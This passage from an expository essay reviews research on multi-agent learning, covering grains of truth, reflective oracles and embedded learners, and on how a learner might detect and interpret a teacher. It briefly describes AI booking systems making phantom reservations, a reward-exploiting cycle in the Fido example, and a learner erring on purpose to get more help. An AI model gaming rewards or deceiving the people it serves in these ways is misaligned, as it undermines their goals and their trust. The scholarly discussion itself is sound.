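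Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing hypothesis by hand fails when two learners are trying to predict each other. If we add the first learner's policy to the second learner's hypotheses, the second learner's beliefs change, and so does its best policy. The new policy may be missing from the first learner's hypotheses, and adding it there changes the first learner's policy in turn. We need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of learners who use that same set.

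### A grain of truth

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this problem in 1993 for players who meet in the same game over and over. According to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, they proved that rational players learn to predict each other if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", a positive probability for the strategies that the others actually use. In symbols, if $\mu$ is the true environment and $w$ its prior weight, then

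$$\xi(h) \ge w\,\mu(h) \quad \text{for every history } h, \text{ with } w > 0.$$

The weight can be one in a million or less, as long as it is not zero.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a small example. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Say both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player believes that the other is using a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until some round $t$ or until its opponent defects, and then defects forever. The round $t$ may be infinite.

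If a player is sure that the other will first defect in round 10, the best response is to defect from round 9. This earns 5 instead of 3 in round 9 and loses nothing afterwards, because both players would have defected from round 10 anyway. Defecting from round 9 is also a trigger strategy, so the other player already considers it possible. Whatever probabilities the players start with, their best responses are trigger strategies. Both players' beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, and the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

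*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that the set of trigger strategies loses the property if tit for tat is added. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. After the other player defects, for example, it might be worth cooperating to find out whether they are playing tit for tat. No trigger strategy does this, and neither does tit for tat, so the best response is no longer in the set. Before this paper, only toy examples like the trigger strategies were known to have the property, and several impossibility results suggested that larger sets never would.

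### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large set that does work. They used reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had introduced a year earlier in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they could not compute themselves. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" $T$ may toss coins and consult the same oracle.

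This seems to lead to a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong either way.

Randomising avoids the paradox. The oracle must answer correctly when the true probability is above or below $p$, but it may answer either way when the probability equals $p$. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The question was whether this probability is greater than one half, so the oracle may answer at random without contradiction.

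A learner with such an oracle can predict another learner without simulating it. It can ask the oracle about different values of $p$ to narrow down the probability of the other's next action, and ten questions are enough to estimate it to within a thousandth. This avoids an infinite regress in which each learner simulates the other simulating it.

The learner can also use the oracle to choose its own actions. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.6 from the left door and 0.5 from the right. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

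$$\frac{0.6 - 0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.55$$

and asks whether this is more than one half. The answer is yes, so it picks the left door. If the doors were equally good, the oracle might answer at random, but then either choice would be fine.

Choosing well now requires only what the hypotheses can already use, so the set of programs with access to the oracle contains the best policies for learners that use that set, along with every computable policy. A learner that uses this set can therefore have a grain of truth even if its environment contains other learners as powerful as itself.

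### What the learners end up doing

A learner can have the right hypothesis and still not discover that it is right if it never tries anything that would reveal it. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing its behaviour. But if each starts with a strong belief that any change would mean no reward ever again, neither will experiment, and both can be perfectly rational given their beliefs.

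Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. The learner picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then picks again. This makes it experiment enough to learn. They prove that, in any computable environment, if all the learners do this, the probability that each one is responding almost as well as possible to the others approaches 1. The theorem does not specify how long this takes. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the full proofs.

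Wyeth and colleagues stress that the result holds even if the players are not aware at first that the others exist. This comes close to showing that an ideal learner can infer the existence of other agents, since it receives only percepts and rewards and still ends up responding well to other learners like itself.

Wyeth and colleagues note that the learner's hypotheses need not distinguish an opponent from any other part of the environment. A program that the learner comes to consider likely might contain a second agent, but nothing in the learner marks that part of the program as an agent. The theorem guarantees good responses, which is the weakest of the three readings of "infers that another agent exists".

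Another limitation Leike and colleagues mention is that learners typically do not find out what the others would do in situations that never come up. A learner that has settled into following the lights may therefore never learn how the TEACHER differs from the WIRED DEVICE.

### Could anything compute this?

No program can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that some are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that converge on the right answer, without showing how close they are. The learners that use Thompson sampling can be limit-computable too. According to Meulemans and colleagues, AIXI is not, so in this sense a learner that can represent agents as capable as itself is easier to approximate than AIXI, which cannot represent its equals.

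The 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues fills some gaps in the 2016 paper, with which it shares two authors. It gives a full proof that players who simply maximise expected reward, without Thompson sampling, approach equilibrium in a known repeated game. It also shows that these players need not know that their opponents reason in the same way, a condition treated as necessary in the earlier paper.

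The solution still depends on delicate conditions. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that players in games like matching pennies fail to learn to predict each other if the rewards are changed by tiny random amounts. Rational players randomize only when both options are exactly equally good, and the change makes exact ties practically impossible. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of environments does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties. This reply protects the theorem but doesn't make exact ties any more plausible in other settings.

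A bigger worry is that all the players have to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues themselves find this assumption hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, but a learner that has never met anybody shares no culture with its teacher.

### Learners that also predict themselves

The likelihood ratios in the earlier sections left out the learner's own choices, because its policy was the same under every hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues think omitting them is a mistake when the environment contains similar agents. They call a learner "decoupled" if it treats its own policy as separate from the world it is learning about. Such a learner can miss that its own behaviour is evidence about others built in the same way. It also leaves itself out of its model of the world, even though other learners are forming beliefs about it.

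Their alternative is an "embedded" learner, whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the learner. Each universe $\lambda$ predicts the learner's actions as well as its percepts, and the learner updates on both. After it takes action $a$ following history $h$, the weight of a universe becomes

$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h) \times \frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)},$$

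where $\lambda(a \mid h)$ is the probability of the action in that universe, and $\rho(a \mid h)$ is the average over all universes. For a decoupled learner, this step does not exist.

The difference is easiest to see in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. Suppose the learner thinks the other player is equally likely to be an exact copy of itself or a player that tosses a coin. It also considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect. It then gives a weight of 1/4 to universes where two copies cooperate, 1/4 to universes where two copies defect, and 1/2 to universes with a coin tosser.

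If the agent cooperates, the weight of two cooperating copies doubles to 1/2 and the weight of two defecting copies drops to zero. The chance that the other player cooperates is then 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the agent defects, that chance is 1/4 by the same reasoning.

| | Chance that the other cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded learner cooperates | 3/4 | 2.25 |
| Embedded learner defects | 1/4 | 2 |
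| Decoupled learner cooperates | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Decoupled learner defects | 1/2 | 3 |

The embedded learner cooperates and the decoupled one defects. If the other player really is a copy, embedded learners get 3 each and decoupled learners get 1 each.

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. They hold that the learner should consider only what its action causes, and cooperating does not cause the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues follow evidential decision theory instead, partly because it makes this kind of cooperation possible and partly because it fits how current AI models make predictions. One can accept their point about prediction without settling this dispute, because a learner can treat its past actions as evidence about a similar agent without choosing its next action for the evidence it would provide.

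Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded learner comes to predict both itself and the others accurately if its prior gives the true universe nonzero probability, a condition called a grain of truth. They also construct sets of universes that meet this condition. Some of these use reflective oracles, and others use a new universal predictor whose hypotheses are programs that can consult the predictor itself.

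At the doors, the learner and the TEACHER have different jobs, so the learner's choice of door is little help in predicting where the next light will appear. The two could still share a way of planning. Meulemans and colleagues show that a preference for simple universes favours similar agents, because what they have in common needs describing only once. If a planner takes 1,000 bits to describe and a goal takes 20, two agents with unrelated planners take 2,040 bits, while two that share a planner take about 1,040. An embedded learner already needs one planner to explain its own actions, so adding a second agent with the same planner takes only about 20 more bits.

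This resembles Mill's argument from analogy, with program length in place of a human body. It gives the learner some reason to try the hypothesis that the source plans as the learner does, but the learner should keep that hypothesis only if it predicts the lights.

### The argument against solipsistic design

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that mainstream AI research ignores other agents in a more basic way. They call a design "solipsistic" if it assumes that the system's behaviour doesn't change the process that generates its data, that the world after deployment will resemble the training data, and that other agents are just patterns to predict.

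They imagine three competing AI booking systems that secure tables for their users by making phantom reservations. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants still end the evening with empty tables. Each system has done what its designers asked. The more a system exploits a regularity in other agents' behaviour, the more reason those agents have to change their behaviour. Something similar could happen at the doors if a teacher noticed that the learner was only copying the lights and stopped providing them.

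Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a capable learner would struggle to predict these reactions, because large deployments create situations with no precedent, people react to being predicted, and there are too many interacting agents to model. They add that even perfect prediction would not make it legitimate to steer people without their participation, but this doesn't affect what a learner can infer.

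The results on reflective oracles answer part of this. The oracles solve the problem of mutual prediction, and Meulemans and colleagues' theorem doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. A learner can also treat everything outside itself as a single environment without being solipsistic. The environment's response can depend on the entire history of interaction, so a teacher that adapts to the learner's behaviour still follows a single rule that the learner could discover.

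However, these theorems assume unlimited computing power and a grain of truth. Trivedi and colleagues' point about the number of interacting agents therefore still applies to any learner that could exist, though it is weaker for two doors and one teacher than for a city full of booking systems.

### A teacher more capable than the learner

All these results concern learners as capable as the agents they face, but a teacher usually knows more than its student and may also reason better. A real learner can only run models that need less computation than it does, so it may have no accurate model of its teacher, for much the same reason that AIXI has no accurate model of another AIXI.

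The learner might still learn the parts of the teacher's behaviour that follow a simple rule, though a result by Wyeth and Hutter (2025) gives some reason for doubt. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* considers an environment that repeats the learner's last action back to it. The paper uses AIXI's usual kind of mixture to predict actions and percepts as one sequence. For some sequences of actions that no program could generate, the mixture never reliably assigns high probability to the next percept matching the action. The unpredictable actions interfere with learning the simple copying rule. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether a learner that used this mixture would ever produce such actions.

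*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns the simple part of its data even if nothing it can represent generates the rest. It also learns rules that only limit the probabilities. For example, if a teacher's lights are always right with a probability between 70% and 90%, but that probability varies for reasons the learner cannot represent, the learner's predictions would still settle into that range. A rule with a longer description may take more prediction error to learn.

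The tests for telling a TEACHER from a WIRED DEVICE also needed only a rough estimate of how a teacher would react, not a full model. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's next move but can be fairly sure who will win. A learner could therefore have good evidence that something is working towards the learner's success without knowing how that thing decides what to do.

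This works only if the teacher's behaviour has patterns simple enough for the learner to find. A teacher has good reason to make its signals easy to learn from, but an agent that wanted to stay hidden could make its lights indistinguishable from NOISE.

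## Recognising that one is being taught

A teacher chooses what its learner perceives in order to change what the learner knows. This distinguishes teaching from other helpful events. A river that leads a lost hiker to a village is helpful, but nobody chose its course to inform the hiker.

By this standard, even the TEACHER at the two doors has hardly taught anything so far. Each light indicates which door to choose in one round, and if the lights stopped, the learner would go back to winning half the time. Teaching has to convey something that stays true after the teacher has gone. Suppose the right-hand door gave the reward in every third round and the left-hand door gave it in all the others. A teacher could light the right-hand door in only those third rounds, so that the exception stood out. A learner that understood why the teacher chose those rounds could find the pattern sooner than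 one that thought the timing was accidental.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish three ways in which examples of a concept can reach a learner:

- In weak sampling, someone picks an object at random and says whether it belongs to the concept. To explain "cat", they might point at a desk and say no.
- In strong sampling, someone picks at random from the things that do belong, and so points at some cat or other.
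- In pedagogical sampling, a teacher favours examples that separate the concept from others the learner might confuse it with.

Only pedagogical sampling depends on what the learner would conclude from each example.

### When the learner is unaware of its teacher

Computer scientists measure how hard something is to teach by counting examples. The standard measure, the teaching dimension, goes back to Goldman and Kearns (1992). For a set $C$ of possible concepts, it is

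$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min\bigl\{|S| : \text{Cons}(S, C) = \{c\}\bigr\},$$

where $S$ is a set of labelled examples and $\text{Cons}(S, C)$ contains the concepts that fit all of them. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that only the right concept fits, and the teaching dimension is the size of that set for the concept that needs the most examples. The learner just crosses off concepts that don't fit. As Walsh and Goschin, in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, point out, it is unaware that it has a teacher.

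The subset teaching dimension, from Zilles and colleagues (2011), instead assumes that teacher and learner each know that the other is doing its job as well as possible. This can greatly reduce the number of examples the learner needs. If at most one of ten switches turns on a lamp, the teacher has to press all ten to convince a learner unaware of the teacher that none of them works. A learner that knows about the teacher needs to see only one switch fail, because the teacher would have pressed a working switch if there were one.

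Walsh and Goschin extend both measures to noisy evidence, such as tosses of a coin whose bias the learner must estimate. By their formula, an unaware learner needs about 185 tosses to be 95% sure that its estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability, and halving the permitted error quadruples that number. If the learner knows it has a teacher, the teacher can stop as soon as the average so far is close enough, and the learner can trust that average because the teacher stopped there. The expected number of tosses then only about doubles when the permitted error halves.

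In much of the work on teaching machines, the learner is unaware that it is being taught. In curriculum learning, for example, a teacher puts the training data in a helpful order, usually from easy to hard, but *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) notes that the learner does not reason about the teaching. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) first trains an artificial student on random examples, then fits a teacher to that student.

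### What a teacher's choice reveals

Shafto and colleagues describe teacher and learner with two equations:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Here $h$ is the concept and $d$ an example. The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the right concept, and the learner updates by Bayes' rule, knowing that the teacher chooses this way. $\alpha$ measures how strongly the teacher favours good examples. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit, and as $\alpha$ grows the teacher comes to pick only the best. Shafto and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$ throughout.

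Suppose the concept is either {1,2} or {2}, both equally likely, and the learner sees the example 2. If someone drew it at random from the concept, it had a probability of 1/2 under {1,2} and 1 under {2}. The learner should therefore give {2} a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Suppose a teacher chose the example for a naive learner who reasons like this. If the concept is {1,2}, showing 1 would make the naive learner certain of the concept, while showing 2 would leave it with a probability of only 1/3. A teacher who picks examples in proportion to these probabilities shows 1 three quarters of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. A learner who knows how the teacher picks should give {2} a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5 after seeing a 2.

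The reasoning can continue, because a teacher who expects this learner has even less reason to show 2 for {1,2}:

| Where the example comes from | Chance of a 2 if the concept is {1,2} | Probability of {2} after a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Teacher of a naive learner | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| One more round of reasoning | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| Another round | 1/8 | 8/9 |

In the limit, a 2 means {2} for certain. Shafto and colleagues take this kind of stable solution as their account of ideal teaching and learning, but do not claim that people work through the steps. According to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), this kind of communication requires recursive theory of mind, in which one agent reasons about how another agent is reasoning about it.

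Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which 73 students used a few points to teach or learn the position of a rectangle. Teachers choosing two points to help a learner strongly preferred the corners when the points were inside the rectangle. Learners who heard that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

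The experimenters told participants that there was a teacher, so no participant had to infer it, and in fact no teacher was present. But the experiment suggests that people's understanding of teachers could come partly from their own experience of teaching. Students who had first played the teacher showed all three of the effects that the model predicted for learners, while the other students showed two. In a later experiment on cause and effect, those who had first played the teacher showed all four predicted effects, and the others again showed two. If people do rely on their experience of teaching, the learner at the doors is at a disadvantage, because it has never taught anyone.

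### Detecting a teacher from the examples

The same model lets a learner test whether it has a teacher at all. Suppose the concept is {1,2} and twelve examples arrive, nine of them 1s. The learner knows what the concept is from the first 1, since 1 does not belong to {2}. A random source would show each number half the time, and a teacher of naive learners would show 1 three quarters of the time. Each 1 therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5 and each 2 multiplies it by 0.5:

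$$1.5^9 \times 0.5^3 \approx 4.8.$$

The data favour a teacher over random sampling by about 5 to 1. A learner that initially thought a teacher a thousand times less likely would need about 53 examples in the same proportions to reach even odds.

Shafto and colleagues suggest a more general version, in which the learner infers $\alpha$ from the examples and so finds out how helpful their source is. Random sampling is the case $\alpha = 0$, so detecting a teacher would mean finding that $\alpha$ is greater than zero.

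A device that shows 1 three quarters of the time for some unrelated reason would produce the same evidence. To rule it out, the learner needs a case where a different example would be helpful. Suppose the possibilities change to {1,2} and {1}. The informative example is then 2, so a teacher of {1,2} should show it three quarters of the time, while the device would still show mostly 1s. If nine of the next twelve examples are 2s, the likelihood ratio is $3^{9-3} = 729$ in favour of the teacher. This test resembles reversing one's response to the lights, except that the source adapts to what the learner might believe instead of to what the learner does. This test works only if the source knows which possibilities the learner is considering.

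The calculation also assumes that the teacher chooses each example as if for a new learner. A sensible teacher would stop after the first 1 or move on to something else. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) found this kind of structure in real teaching, in a study of people who used examples to teach regular expressions (rules that match some strings of text and not others). Their examples came in clusters, so the order carried information that shuffling would remove. A learner that only counted 1s and 2s would miss this evidence.

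### Assuming a teacher who is not there

A learner that wrongly believes it has a teacher draws conclusions that its evidence does not support. If one of the ten switches works and somebody presses a switch at random, the press fails nine times out of ten. After a failed press, a learner that mistook this person for a teacher would conclude that no switch works. In the number example, a learner that sees a randomly drawn 2 should be 67% confident in {2}. If it assumed a teacher, it would be 80% confident, and if it carried the reasoning to its limit, it would be certain.

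Shafto and colleagues produced this mistake in an experiment with drawn lines. They showed 28 people 27 lines between 8 and 22 millimetres long and asked them to choose three to teach somebody else about the distribution of lengths. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line. Another 84 people each saw three lines, either chosen by one of these teachers or selected at random, and then rated how likely lines of other lengths were to belong to the same category. The experimenters told some of them the truth about where the lines came from and misled the others.

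The people who accepted the narrowest range of lengths had seen random lines but believed a teacher had chosen them. Random lines tend to be close together in length, and these participants seem to have assumed a teacher would show them the extremes. Those who accepted the widest range made the opposite mistake, believing that a teacher's lines were random.

Imagining a teacher is a more serious mistake than overlooking one. A learner that overlooks a teacher usually just needs more evidence than necessary, but one that imagines a teacher can become confident of something false and may also stop looking. Shafto and colleagues cite a study by Bonawitz and others in which preschool children explored a toy less after a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated it than after someone without that knowledge produced the same evidence. Exploring less is reasonable if the teacher would have shown them anything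 else worth finding. A learner that does this when there is no teacher would miss whatever else was there, along with the evidence that could correct its mistake.

### Rewards from people

A teacher could also control some of the learner's rewards. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that a learner should treat rewards from a teacher differently from rewards that occur in nature. They distinguish reward, how good an experience is in itself, from value, how much reward a situation or action is expected to lead to. Honey is rewarding, and the path to it has value. An animal alone in the forest has to work out values from the rewards it finds. A teacher may already know the values and can communicate them directly to the learner through praise or scolding.

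Whether a learner treats rewards as goals or as guidance affects what it does when they stop. Ho and colleagues describe a toddler whose mother smiles at her attempts to open a box and then leaves the room. The child would eventually give up if she wanted the smiles, but she has good reason to continue if she took them to mean that she was on the right track.

A learner can also exploit rewards that were only meant as comments on its actions. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, describes a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a path to the house. She gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If Fido wants as many biscuits as possible, he should walk forward, go back and walk forward again, and never enter the house. This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that ends where it started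 with a net gain. To prevent it, the owner would have to punish each backward step enough to cancel the biscuit, or reward Fido only when he arrived.

Ho and colleagues compared two models of Fido. The reward-maximising learner adds up the rewards it expects. The action-signalling learner asks which behaviour the teacher is trying to teach:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*),$$

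where $\pi^*$ is the behaviour the teacher wants, $h$ is the history so far, and $f_i$ is the teacher's response when the learner takes action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. If a teacher rewards 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones, one biscuit makes the odds that a step was correct nine times higher. It gives the learner no reason to repeat the step for another biscuit.

Because the two models require different teaching, Ho and colleagues could test which kind of learner people expect. Participants trained virtual dogs in three sets of experiments. They first responded to single actions, then trained a dog that improved whatever they did, and finally trained dogs run by real learning algorithms of both kinds. In all three, people strongly tended to use rewards as signals. Even when some dogs went back along the path to collect more rewards, people kept rewarding the steps that made going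 back worthwhile.

People seem to think of punishment in a similar way. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, provided it communicates something. In the fuller report, *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people sometimes preferred the harmless kind. These findings about people's expectations do not establish that harmless punishments work.

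All this is good evidence about human teachers, but it does not show that a learner motivated only by reward would come to understand them. If Fido wants only biscuits, his best policy is to walk back and forth forever. Interpreting the biscuits as advice helps him only if the house contains something he would like more, or if he is willing to adopt his owner's preferences.

The learner would also have to know which of its rewards to interpret. Ho and colleagues write that it has to separate the good and bad experiences that a teacher meant as communication from all the rest. Knowing that a person caused the reward is not enough, since people also laugh, for example, without meaning to encourage anything. Humans can rely on cues such as eye contact or hearing their own name, but the learner at the doors has no such cues.

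### Showing and doing

People also change their own actions when they want somebody to learn from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, model this in three steps. Someone who is just doing a task takes efficient actions most of the time. An observer who watches infers the goal with Bayes' rule. Someone who is showing the task chooses actions according to how well this observer would then infer the goal:

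$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha},$$

where $j$ is a sequence of actions and $R$ describes what is rewarding. This is the teacher's equation from above with actions in place of examples.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the correct goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. Going right and then up to the goal in the upper right corner was as short as going up and then right, but at first it looked like heading for the goal in the lower right corner. For the two goals where one route was clearer than the other, people who were showing a partner the goal took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach it.

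In the second experiment, coloured tiles could be safe or deduct points. People doing the task walked efficiently to the end, while people showing it made detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth between safe tiles. These actions are inefficient for reaching the end but useful for showing somebody which colours are safe.

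A learner could use this kind of waste as evidence of teaching. A detour that serves no purpose in the task is unlikely if the other agent is only doing the task, and much more likely if it is demonstrating the task. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in a later paper that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations get their special meaning from a shared understanding that the actor wants to convey something. An observer without that understanding might think the actor was bad at the task.

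In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) tested whether observers learn more when they are told that they are being taught. They showed the 464 recorded demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment to new participants, who had to say which colours were safe. They told half of these observers that the demonstrator was trying to show them. Telling observers this raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of only 1.14. The demonstrator's intention made a larger difference, as the odds were about 1.5 times as high for demonstrations that people had made in order to show the task as for the other demonstrations.

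In this task, most of the benefit came from having a teacher. Recognising the teacher added little, much less than in the example of the ten switches, probably because a walk over safe tiles is good evidence that they are safe, whatever the reason for the walk. A learner motivated only by reward would gain a great deal from recognising its teacher in some environments and almost nothing in others.

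### Natural pedagogy

Human infants may not need to infer from statistics that they are being taught. According to the theory of natural pedagogy, which the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely developed, evolution has prepared infants for teaching. Moll (2020), in *How Young Children Learn from Others*, describes three parts of this preparation. Infants are sensitive to ostensive cues, which are signals such as eye contact, baby talk or the infant's name that mark what follows as meant for them. They expect the adult to refer to something next. They also tend to assume that what the adult then shows them is true in general, not just here and now.

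Csibra and Gergely think this system evolved about 2.5 million years ago, when human ancestors began to make tools. Watching someone chip a stone does not reveal which movements matter or why, so learners needed somebody to point these things out.

Shafto and colleagues see the theory as complementary to their own model, which concerns the likelihood of the examples. An assumption that teachers convey general facts instead affects the learner's prior.

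A study by Topál and others supports the idea that ostensive cues change what infants learn. An adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container and then, in full view, under another. Ten-month-olds often kept searching under the first container, but did so much less when the adult had not called their name or made eye contact with them. Csibra and Gergely explain that the cues led infants to learn a general fact, that toys go under the first container. If they are right, this is another case of learners assuming they are being taught when they are not.

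Cecilia Heyes and others reply that infants learn to respond to such cues. Much of the evidence on both sides concerns gaze following, which Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, review:

| Evidence for an inborn sensitivity | Reply |
|---|---|
| Newborns detect an object faster if a drawn face has just looked towards it. | The effect appears only if they can see the eyes move, so motion may explain it. |
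| Six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze only after eye contact or baby talk. | They also did so after the adult had shivered, and in a larger study without any cue. |
| Infants of five to seven months in Vanuatu, where parents interact with them face to face less often, follow gaze too. | They may have followed the movement or outline of the head. |

Nagai and others had shown that a robot can learn to follow gaze without any idea of communication. An experimenter looked at an object, and the robot turned its head. If the object was then in the centre of the robot's view, its neural network stayed the same. Otherwise, the network changed at random. The robot learned to follow gaze left and right before it learned to follow it up and down, because the images of the experimenter's face varied more from side to side.

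Silverstein and colleagues tested whether infants learn in the same order. They showed them a face surrounded by four copies of an object, and the eyes then turned towards one copy. Of the time twelve-month-olds spent looking at the objects, they spent 34% on that copy when it was to the left or right and 18% when it was above or below; chance would be 25%. When a single object simply appeared, they looked at it about equally well in every direction. Six-month-olds did not follow the gaze, and eighteen-month-olds followed it only to the left or right.

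This fits the robot's first stage, and natural pedagogy does not predict it. But Silverstein and colleagues did not find an age at which infants followed the gaze up and down, so the second stage remains unconfirmed. They acknowledge that infants who learn through reward may also understand intentions.

The dispute affects what infants can tell us about the learner at the doors. An inborn response to ostensive cues would be a built-in detector for teachers, which this learner does not have. If infants learn the response, they are a better precedent, but they may learn only what the robot did, that turning one's head the way a face turns leads to something interesting. That is sensitivity to another agent, which is much less than recognising that the agent is teaching.

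### Teaching as a joint activity

Moll objects to natural pedagogy for a different reason. In that theory, the adult's signals trigger processes in the child. Moll thinks teaching is instead "second-personal", meaning that teacher and child relate to each other as "you" and both know they are working together to help the child learn. In her view, children are aware of themselves as learners who need other people.

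Moll supports this with an experiment in which four-year-olds had to get an object out of a tube too narrow for their hands. They could pour in water to float the object up, but children of this age rarely discover this by themselves. Some of the children first watched a video of a puppet using water to free a ball from a channel. In one condition, child and experimenter came across the video seemingly by accident, and the experimenter remarked that the puppet was using water to get the ball out. In the other, she said she wanted to show the child something, and summed up the video with "Water can be used as a tool". Most children in the second condition solved the problem, while those in the first did no better than children who had seen no video.

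Moll concludes that the children recognised teaching and understood that it conveys general knowledge. But the experimenter also gave the two groups different information. Hearing that water can be used as a tool gives a child a strong hint, whether or not the child sees the speaker as a teacher. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of being addressed by a teacher from the effect of hearing a more useful sentence.

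Children's requests for help are more direct evidence of a joint activity. Around 40% of the children in the tube experiment turned to the adult for her knowledge, although she had repeatedly asked them to manage alone. Moll reports that they were frustrated by their own lack of skill, not the loss of the object, and that they would not have been happier if the adult had solved the problem for them.

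If Moll is right, a learner that has inferred from the statistics of its examples that somebody is choosing them is still not taking part in teaching in the full human sense, because the teacher and the learner do not yet share that knowledge. If the learner at the doors made errors on purpose to get more lights, that would be a small step towards such teaching, because the errors would work like a request for help, though a teacher might take them for ordinary mistakes.

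The number game also relies on the teacher and the learner both already understanding that a number the teacher shows, such as 2, is an example of the concept. Nobody has told the learner at the doors what a light is an example of, so even if it were sure that it had a teacher, it would still have to work out what the teacher's signals meant.

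## Working out what an unknown teaching signal means

In *An intriguing AI paradigm*, Grizou (2019) asks whether somebody who knows neither chess nor French could learn the rules of chess from a person speaking French. The problem is circular because the student has to understand the instructions to learn the game, but has to know the game to work out what the instructions mean.

Engineers usually add a calibration phase so that the machine doesn't have to infer the task and the meanings of the user's signals at the same time. They ask the user to perform a task specified to the machine in advance, which lets it match each signal to its meaning. This doesn't help a learner that starts with neither the task nor the meanings.

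The learner at the two doors can sometimes avoid the circle too, because its payoffs give it separate information about the task. Suppose a ping follows every correct choice and a buzz follows every wrong one. A learner that also receives payoffs can count how often each sound occurs with each payoff. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) describes a robot that does something similar. It learns a task, such as finding its way through a maze, from a reward function or a person's evaluations, and uses these to work out what the person's other signals, such as pointing, mean. The circle returns if the payoffs stop or come too late to show which choice produced them, because the learner then has only the sounds to learn from.

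### Supposing each task in turn

*Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* (Grizou, 2022) demonstrates a solution with a machine for entering a PIN. The screen shows the digits 0 to 9, some in yellow and some in grey, above nine blank buttons. The user privately decides which buttons mean "yellow" and which mean "grey", then presses one to report the current colour of the digit they want. The colours change, and the user presses again. Since each colour needs at least one button, there are $2^9 - 2 = 510$ ways to assign the colours to the buttons. The machine is given neither the assignment nor the digit.

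The machine tests each of the ten digits as the one the user might want. If the user wants a 1, every press must have meant whatever colour the 1 had at that moment. If that would make the same button mean yellow on one occasion and grey on another, the machine rules out the 1. Eventually only one digit is left, and the machine can work out what each button means from the colour that digit had when the user pressed it.

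In general, the method has four steps:

1. Suppose that one of the possible tasks is the right one.
2. Label every past signal with what a teacher of that task would have meant by it.
3. Measure how consistently these labels fit the signals.
4. Repeat this for the other tasks and keep the most consistent one.

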